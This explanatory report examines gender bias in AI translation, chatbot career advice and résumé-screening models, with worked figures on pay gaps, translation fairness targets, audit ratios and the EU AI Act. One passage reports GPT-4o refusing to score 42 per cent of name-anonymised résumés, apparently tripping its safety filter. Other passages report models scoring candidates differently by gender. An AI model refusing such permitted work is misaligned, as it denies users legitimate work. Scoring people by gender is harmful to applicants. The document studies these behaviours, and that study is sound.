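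The percentage grows only if something lowers her pay again. If she changes jobs and each new employer starts from her previous salary, following the same advice at five negotiations would leave her 7.7 per cent behind. If a fifth of offers involved the advice and half of people followed it, women's average pay would be about 0.8 per cent lower after five rounds, which would raise the EU gap to roughly 11.8 per cent. If employers or chatbots instead start from the market rate each time, the earlier losses disappear and she is again 1.6 per cent behind.

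On Hired.com, the gap in requested salaries between men and women was around 1 per cent among candidates with up to four years of experience and close to 5 per cent among those with more than ten. Roussille suggests this may be because people learn about pay mainly from colleagues of their own gender, and fewer women reach senior jobs, so experienced women have fewer people to ask. The gap could also be accumulating over women's careers.

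### Advantages in female-dominated jobs

Women's higher scores in heavily female jobs could make up for the interviews they lose elsewhere, but not necessarily for the lost pay. If the software turns a few women away from €25 jobs and helps the same number into €20 jobs, as many women have work as before, but their average pay is lower. The gain would offset the loss of pay only if female-dominated jobs paid as well as male-dominated ones.

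Women could earn more in total while the pay gap widened. Suppose an employer follows models like those Gerszberg and colleagues tested, and hires 114 women for every 100 it would have hired if it treated them like men, but pays each 3 per cent less. The women's combined pay rises by about 11 per cent, but the lower offers would widen the pay gap because it compares only people who have jobs.

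## What a fair output would be, and whether corrections work

To correct a biased translation system or chatbot, developers have to decide what it should produce instead. The output could match labour statistics, give women and men equal shares, avoid gender, or leave the choice to the user. These four targets conflict even on a short sentence like the Turkish *o bir hemşire* ("he or she is a nurse").

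### Four targets for one sentence

Suppose that 1,000 people translate the sentence into English, each with a particular nurse in mind, and that 900 of those nurses are women.

| Target | Output | Women called "he" | Men called "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match labour statistics, using the likelier pronoun | "She" every time | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 |
| Match labour statistics, drawing at random | "She" 90% of the time | 90 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
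| Give equal shares | "She" 50% of the time | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 |
| Avoid gender | "They" every time | 0 | 0 |
| Offer both forms | "She" and "he" every time | 0, if users choose correctly | 0, if users choose correctly |

In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh defend using labour statistics and count a translator as unbiased if it picks the majority gender for each job. Picking the majority makes fewer mistakes than any other way of guessing, but in a job held mostly by women, every mistake is a man translated as a woman. It also isn't obvious which country's statistics to use, because the training text could reflect the society of either the source or the target language.

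Other researchers want "he" and "she" used equally often. Farkas and Németh object that an uneven split may only reflect inequality in the world. Equal use also produces the most errors in the table, 500 in all, but it is the only approach that is wrong equally often for women and men. Choosing between the two targets therefore partly means deciding whether to have fewer errors or to spread them evenly.

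A translator can avoid guessing a person's gender by using neutral wording. English has "they", but Spanish has only *enfermera* and *enfermero* for a nurse, so a neutral translation needs a phrase like *trabaja en enfermería* ("works in nursing"). Neutral wording can also lose information. If the previous sentence was about the user's sister, for example, "they" is a worse translation than "she".

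Offering both the masculine and feminine forms lets the person who knows the right one choose. This works well for one sentence but badly for a long text, since a letter that mentions five people of unstated gender has 32 possible versions. The translation tool Fairslator instead asks about each person, which would take only five questions. Its maker argues that such questions help users who can't read the target language, though he had not run a full comparison with Google Translate. Neither method helps when a website translates thousands of job adverts with nobody to choose.

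In 2021, Google's researchers released a set of translated Wikipedia biographies to help developers keep a person's gender consistent from one sentence to the next. According to MultiLingual's *Google Releases Dataset to Address Gender Bias*, they wrote that they "don't aim to be prescriptive" about the best approach.

### Stories and decisions about people

The right target depends on the task. A user who asks what share of nurses are women needs the labour statistics. Someone who asks for a story about a nurse probably doesn't want to answer questions first, and one fictional nurse can't reflect a workforce that is 90 per cent female. For stories, the relevant measure is the share of nurses who are women across many outputs, and reasonable people can disagree about what it should be. A realistic hospital novel might need mostly female nurses, while a publisher of children's books might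 want equal numbers of men and women.

Gender shares are a bad target for decisions about individuals. If 50 women and 50 men with equal qualifications apply for 20 nursing posts, a tool that matched the gender split of the workforce would pick 18 women and two men, and a woman's chance would be nine times a man's. An employer can't tell which applicant is the better nurse from the fact that most nurses are women. Equal shares can be just as unfair. If 90 women and ten men apply and each gender gets ten posts, every man gets a job but only one woman in nine does.

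Some people think gender should sometimes count. Rozado contrasts individual fairness, which means treating people the same whatever their group, with group fairness, which can mean treating them differently so that groups end up with more equal results. But an employer who wants more male nurses can pursue that goal openly, for instance by advertising to men. Nobody chose a language model's hidden preference, and it may be the opposite of what the employer wants.

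Career advice is also about a person, and the targets conflict there too. In the Dhaka experiment, the neutral assistant recommended typically male jobs to women exactly as often as to men. Hossain and colleagues describe this as a male default that flattens bias instead of removing it. But the advice was fair by the standard that gender should not count, although it was far from matching the jobs women do now.

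### Paired translations

Google Translate adopted the fourth target in December 2018. It began to show both feminine and masculine forms for single words such as "surgeon" when translating from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for phrases and sentences when translating from Turkish into English (Kuczmarski, 2018, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*). The launch did not include non-binary gender.

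Google Translate's original method detected that a query was gender-neutral, generated feminine and masculine translations separately, and checked them. The two often differed in more than gender, in which case the system showed only one. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that the system failed to show both translations for up to 40 per cent of the queries that should have had them.

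The replacement works in three steps:

1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
2. If the translation contains a gender that the source doesn't, a second model rewrites it in the other gender.
3. A final check confirms that the two versions differ only in gender.

To train the rewriting model, Google's engineers swapped the pronouns in English sentences. Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", they used a language model to pick the more natural version. The finished model produced the requested gender 99 per cent of the time.

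Johnson measures success by how much less often the system chooses a gender that the source leaves open:

$$\text{bias reduction}=1-\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{old}}}$$

If the old system made such a choice in 90 per cent of cases and the new one does so in 45 per cent, the reduction is 50 per cent. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60 per cent with the original method to 95 per cent with the replacement, and it was at least 90 per cent for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97 per cent of the time.

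These improvements are large, but they apply only to the kind of query the feature covers. In August 2020, according to Farkas and Németh, a Hungarian user who typed several sentences at once still got only one pronoun per sentence. According to Google's help page in June 2026, the feature offers both forms for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, and doesn't yet work with every Google Translate option. A jobseeker who translates a whole CV may therefore get no choice of gender.

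The evidence for gender-neutral rewriting is weaker. Language models are still poor at neutral wording, especially outside English, and the automatic scorers that Zaranis and colleagues tested usually gave it lower scores. Using neutral Spanish in job adverts had an average effect of about zero on women's share of applicants. Neutral wording may still be more respectful, which is reason enough to use it, but employers shouldn't expect it to change who applies.

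### Telling the model to be fair

An employer who uses a commercial model can't retrain it, so the easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. Carrasco Farré told SMC España that many companies rely on such instructions. He added that in the study by Elass and colleagues, asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent.

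The original penalty in heavily male jobs was about 2.7 per cent, so the second instruction overshot it more than sevenfold. Antipov reports that it raised women's scores regardless of occupation, including in those where women were already ahead. An instruction like this changes the model's overall preference without specifically correcting its stereotypes.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested a much more detailed instruction in Japanese. They took 60 real American résumés, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them into the standard Japanese format, and gave each one 12 women's and 12 men's first names with the surname Sato. Five models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for a job as a finance manager or secretary, or as a doctor or nurse.

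Women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. The researchers then told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender and not to infer gender from the name. Women still scored 0.14 points higher. Llama 3.3 had been the only model without a statistically significant preference for women, but it showed one after this instruction.

The fall could easily be due to chance, though the margin of error also allows for a reduction of about two-fifths. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, and another might do better. Still, the two studies had similar results even though the models in each were biased differently. An employer who adds "be gender-neutral" to a prompt has no good reason to believe it worked.

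### Removing names

In the Japanese test, a program called OpenAI Privacy Filter replaced every name with a placeholder, which removed 0.135 points of the 0.139-point gap. This result was close to inevitable because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Without it they were identical, so any remaining gap had to be noise. The test shows that the models had been reacting to names, but not what would happen with real applicants, whose résumés differ in other ways.

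GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42 per cent of the résumés with placeholders, apparently because they triggered its safety filter, so the researchers had to leave the model out of the comparison.

Removing only some of the gender cues achieves much less. When Rozado deleted the line that stated each candidate's gender but left the names, the share of choices that went to women fell only from 56.4 to 54.1 per cent, so about two thirds of the excess over an even split remained.

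Real résumés contain many other clues to gender, such as a women's college, a netball team, maternity leave or the applicant's choice of words. Researchers at the University of Melbourne concluded that it is "near-impossible to gender-blind a CV", according to Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study in which hobbies and languages still produced demographic bias in hiring decisions after researchers had removed the names.

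A simple model shows how much of a penalty could survive. If a tool takes $d$ points off everyone it treats as a woman, and its guess is right for a share $q$ of both women and men, the average gap is

$$dq-d(1-q)=d(2q-1)$$

With names visible, $q$ is close to 1 and the whole penalty remains. If $q$ is 0.5, the tool does no better than chance and the gap disappears. The program that Elass and colleagues trained on wording alone was right 81 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, 62 per cent of the penalty would remain, or 1.24 of the two points. Some men would also lose points because they write in ways the tool associates with women.

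That is a warning rather than an estimate, because models wrote those CVs and a screening tool may not use every clue that a purpose-built program can find. Removing more clues would reduce $q$, but it would also delete real qualifications, such as a degree from a women's college. Removing names is still worth doing because it is easy and removes the clearest signal, but the employer needs to keep a separate record of applicants' gender so that the results can be checked.

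### Changing the model itself

Post-training reaches every user without requiring better prompts, but it can also create a new imbalance. In the 2024 *JobFair* tests by Wang and colleagues, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* describes experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues, who suspected that human feedback had made ChatGPT focus on including women in traditionally male fields and protecting them from harm.

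Post-training increased the share of women in OLMo's stories but did not make the ranking of jobs by their share of women less stereotyped, so developers who want less stereotyping have to train the model to reduce the differences between jobs. Other researchers have tried editing a model's internal representation of gender. This requires access to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), which customers of Claude, GPT or Gemini don't have.

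### Audit ratios

Prompts and name removal can both fail, so employers need to check what their tools do. The usual measure is the ratio of two groups' selection rates, which Bommasani and colleagues used to check pymetrics' models. Under the four-fifths rule, which American agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a rough guide, and a smaller difference can still be unlawful.

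New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, calls the same measure the impact ratio. Employers who use automated tools to substantially assist or replace hiring decisions must have had the tools independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary that includes the ratios. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

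If 50 per cent of men and 45.2 per cent of women pass the simulated filter of Elass and colleagues, the ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. But the ratio depends on how strict the filter is. If scores follow bell curves and the employer keeps only the top 10 per cent of men, the same difference in scores gives a ratio of about 0.80. With the top 5 per cent, it falls to 0.77. A tool could therefore meet the threshold in a company with many vacancies and fall below it in one with few, even if it scored women the same way in both.

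Opposite penalties can cancel out in this ratio, as they do in average scores. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to be mechanics, 900 women and 100 men apply to be secretaries, and the tool passes 50 per cent of the majority gender and 35 per cent of the minority for each job. The ratio is 0.70 for each job, which is below the threshold. Across both jobs, however, 485 women and 485 men pass, so the ratio is 1.00.

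This is why Carrasco Farré wants auditors to test each occupation. The Japanese test found no opposite penalties, as women's advantage was about as large for doctors and finance managers as for nurses. But an auditor can find that out only by looking at the jobs separately.

Such audits need a lot of data. If women are 8 per cent of applicants for a heavily male job, an auditor would need about 11,500 applicants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 50 and 45.2 per cent. Few employers have that many applicants for one occupation. A counterfactual audit is more practical because the auditor can make as many pairs of CVs as needed.

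It also measures whether a tool treats equally qualified men and women alike, which the impact ratio can't. Suppose half of the women who apply for a job are qualified but only a quarter of the men, and that a tool passes 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their gender. Then 50 per cent of the women pass and 35 per cent of the men, a ratio of 0.70. This is below the four-fifths threshold, even though the tool treats equally qualified people alike. Lowering the pass mark for men would fix the ratio, but the tool would then treat equally qualified men and women differently. Rozado describes this as the conflict between individual and group fairness. Employers should run both tests, and treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate rather than proof that the tool is biased.

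### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including systems that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Many tools for promotion, dismissal and monitoring at work are in the same class. Providers have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers have to assign competent staff to that oversight and tell applicants that the system is in use. The Act doesn't set an impact ratio or require results for each occupation.

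The 2024 text set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an employer should check the date in the current consolidated text.

A general translation system isn't on the high-risk list. The Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that needn't count as high-risk, even when it feeds into a listed use. A translated reference that wrongly describes a Turkish surgeon as a man would therefore probably fall outside the recruitment rules, although ordinary discrimination law could still apply to what the employer did with it.

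A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people ask it for career or salary advice. The companies that supply the underlying models have had separate duties since August 2025, mainly to document the models and publish a summary of the training content. But an employer who sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants is using it for a purpose listed as high-risk, and may take on a provider's duties as well as a user's.
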